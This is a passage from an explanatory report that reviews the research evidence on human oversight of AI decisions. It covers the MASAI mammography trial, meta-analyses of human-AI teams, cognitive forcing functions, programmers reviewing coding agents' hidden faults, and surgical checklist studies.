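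The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

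Nobody in the experiment had the job of preventing discrimination. Participants earned money according to how well their chosen applicants had done, so they had a financial reason to follow even the discriminatory AI. The experiment is good evidence that a warning is not enough when people have an incentive to ignore it, but weaker evidence about trained overseers whose employer rewards them for stopping discriminatory decisions.

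### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence for human review comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, which changed how radiologists divided their work. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or a version with AI.

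In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas. Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reports that the radiologists looked at each mammogram first without these marks and then with them.

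Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to detect and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the numbers of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

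| | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | | 44% lower |

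The gains in detection and workload came with no increase in false alarms. The trial aimed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim. Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists using AI also found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other 65 might have taken longer to cause symptoms, in which case finding them early could still help. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

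The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it doesn't show which part of the new one made the difference. Most plausibly, the AI directed the second radiologist's time to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Reading every mammogram once instead of twice would have cut the work by about half, so a 44% saving left time to read only a small share twice. This works only if the risk score is good. In a study of Norwegian data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The second radiologist would therefore have seen most of the cancers, among far fewer healthy women than usual.

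The order of reading may also have helped. Radiologists who look at a mammogram before they see the AI's marks can form their own opinion first, and are perhaps less likely to treat an unmarked area as safe. The radiologists were also doing their ordinary job, with the authority to call a woman back, and were not asked to supervise a machine on top of a full day's reading.

The scheme's obvious weak point is that it can leave cancers with one reader instead of two. Under MASAI's rule, this would have happened to more than half of the interval cancers in the Norwegian data, because only 45% had received the top score.

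AI may not bring the same gain in detection at other hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of different ways to combine AI with radiologists, found that using AI to sort mammograms left detection about the same and reduced recalls by 11%. When AI replaced one of the two readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. Much of this variation depended on how hospitals settled disagreements between the AI and the radiologist. Recalls rose sharply when hospitals called back every woman whom either one flagged.

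MASAI also did not test AI alone, so it doesn't prove that the radiologists were necessary. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as standard reading (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Hospitals may have good reasons to keep a radiologist involved, such as preventing unnecessary recalls or noticing when the software breaks, but they can't assume that doing so finds more cancer.

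### When people and AI do better together

MASAI is one carefully designed trial. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Most of the AI systems were not generative.

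The researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, an organisation that cared only about the scores in these experiments would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

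The average hides an important difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same screens and similar participants for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
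| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling a system that is better at it, so many of their corrections will be wrong.

The type of task mattered too. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between fixed options, such as whether a review was fake. They did slightly better at creating something, such as a piece of writing, although that gain, taken by itself, could have been due to chance. Approving or rejecting an AI's output is a choice between fixed options, so the first result is more relevant to checkpoints.

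There were already signs in 2024 that the average might be changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. Newer research has not confirmed the improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by late October 2026 they had results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35).

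The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. This is a serious gap for oversight, because a company that has already decided to use an AI system needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the system alone. If people using AI are compared only with people working without it, a reviewer who adds nothing can look useful. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

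As AI improves, people working alone will outperform it on fewer tasks, so a general human check will probably raise the average score on fewer tasks too. Dividing the work may be more promising. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways that explain the improvement. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work by hand. Still, the finding fits MASAI, where the AI sorted the mammograms and the radiologists decided which women to call back.

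Average scores also don't measure how well reviewers prevent serious errors, which is one of the main reasons for oversight. Suppose a reviewer wrongly changes ten invoices by £5 each but stops one fraudulent payment of £50,000. The reviewer has lowered the share of invoices handled correctly but saved the company nearly £50,000. We can't tell from these analyses how often that happens.

### Making people decide before they see the AI's answer

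Researchers have tested several ways to stop people accepting AI advice too easily. One is a cognitive forcing function, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrate, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it.

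These steps reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. The main comparison combined all three, so it is weak evidence for adding a delay alone. People can spend a pause looking at their phones instead of thinking. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, note that the steps that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating, so employees may press for their removal.

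*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The forcing functions were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Violence is hard to predict, so participants who recorded their own answer first may have had little reason to trust it over the AI's.

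Explanations seem to help mainly when they make checking easier. In five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. At the manufacturer, showing the invoice total next to the purchase order total would let a clerk compare them in seconds, while a paragraph about why the agent classed the supplier as trustworthy would not help with that check.

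AI agents often show people a plan before starting work, and Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would make people more careful. They gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI assistant. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the assistant's plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two questions may have been no better, or even worse. But participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose between the questions by asking its staff would probably have picked the less effective one.

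### Responsibility, experience of errors and feedback

Holding people accountable can help, depending on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with a simulated flight task. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed less bad advice from an automated aid. Holding participants accountable for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit.

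People also seem to learn more from seeing an error than from hearing that errors are possible. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. The Joint Research Centre, by contrast, only warned people that the AI might lead them to discriminate, without showing them a case in which it had chosen the wrong applicant.

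Regular feedback could give reviewers the same kind of experience at work. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment gave people 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback, so they had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable.

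When people got feedback, they and the AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they tended to do slightly worse (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Perhaps people need to see how an explanation turns out before they can tell a good one from one that only sounds good. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and the estimates with feedback are uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain. The idea that feedback helps is promising but should be tested directly.

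Some organisations can give their reviewers feedback more easily than others. A manufacturer that pays a bill twice will usually find out within weeks. An employer may never find out that an applicant it rejected would have been excellent, so its reviewers could go on making the same mistake for years.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Evidence about agents is newer and mostly comes from software development. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a hidden fault that the checks missed in two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

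Participants readily noticed the visible faults but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden ones, or 39%. Managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues found a similar share, 41%, but the tasks were too different for the match to mean much. In 79% of cases where they missed a hidden fault, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager could not have relied on their assurance that they had checked it properly.

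The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the hidden fault than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of that difference must be the time it took to fix the fault. Knowledge of programming also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason to choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with the tool.

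After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their code had performed. The share of hidden faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Feedback may have helped, but every participant received it, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

A visible fault seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so the effect may not be real.

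The agent's code was wrong in four of six tasks. Errors are usually much rarer in real work, so reviewers there may miss an even larger share of them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of records from real software projects, found that individual reviewers became more willing to approve AI agents' code as they gained experience. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the developers of all four agents in the study updated them during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it was better.

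*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. This suggests that they were not simply approving it without scrutiny, although the extra rounds could also mean that the code was harder to understand or needed more corrections. The finding does not rule out that reviewers ask many questions at first and fewer as the months pass.

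Neither study was a trial. There seems to be no published field experiment in which a company randomly assigned different review arrangements to its AI agents and counted the errors that got through. A large software company could run such an experiment using the staggered design described earlier for a 90-day review rule.

### What happened when hospitals adopted surgical checklists

Surgery is a useful comparison because researchers have studied the same added check both in a few selected hospitals and across a whole region. The check is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The team stops three times, before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies.

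Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
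| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

In the first study, which covered eight hospitals, deaths fell by nearly half. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death there ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The Ontario study therefore had enough patients to rule out a fall close to that in the eight hospitals, though a modest benefit remains possible.

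One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams used the checklist differently from teams in the eight hospitals. Those hospitals had volunteered, trained their teams and worked with researchers who followed the results. Ontario largely let its hospitals decide how to introduce the checklist. They reported using it in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely reason for the result was that many teams had not really used the checklist.

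The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were following their results. The hospitals completed a full set of six basic safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%, and that improvement may not have been enough to prevent nearly half of the deaths.

Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Their death rate before they adopted the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after adopting it, partly because the Ontario study included many low-risk operations. Some teams were probably already confirming the patient's identity and allergies long before the checklist was introduced. The study compared only the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after, which may have been too soon for new habits to form.

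A later trial suggests that the checklist can work and that the first study's good result was not due only to its design. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, which provided the comparison group that the first study lacked. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could have been chance. Two hospitals are too few to be conclusive, but the three studies together make it likely that the checklist's effect depends a good deal on how a hospital introduces it.

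A company that orders every team to add a human approval step by the end of the month is in much the same position as Ontario. To get results more like Norway's, it will probably have to train the reviewers and give them time to pause and check the work.
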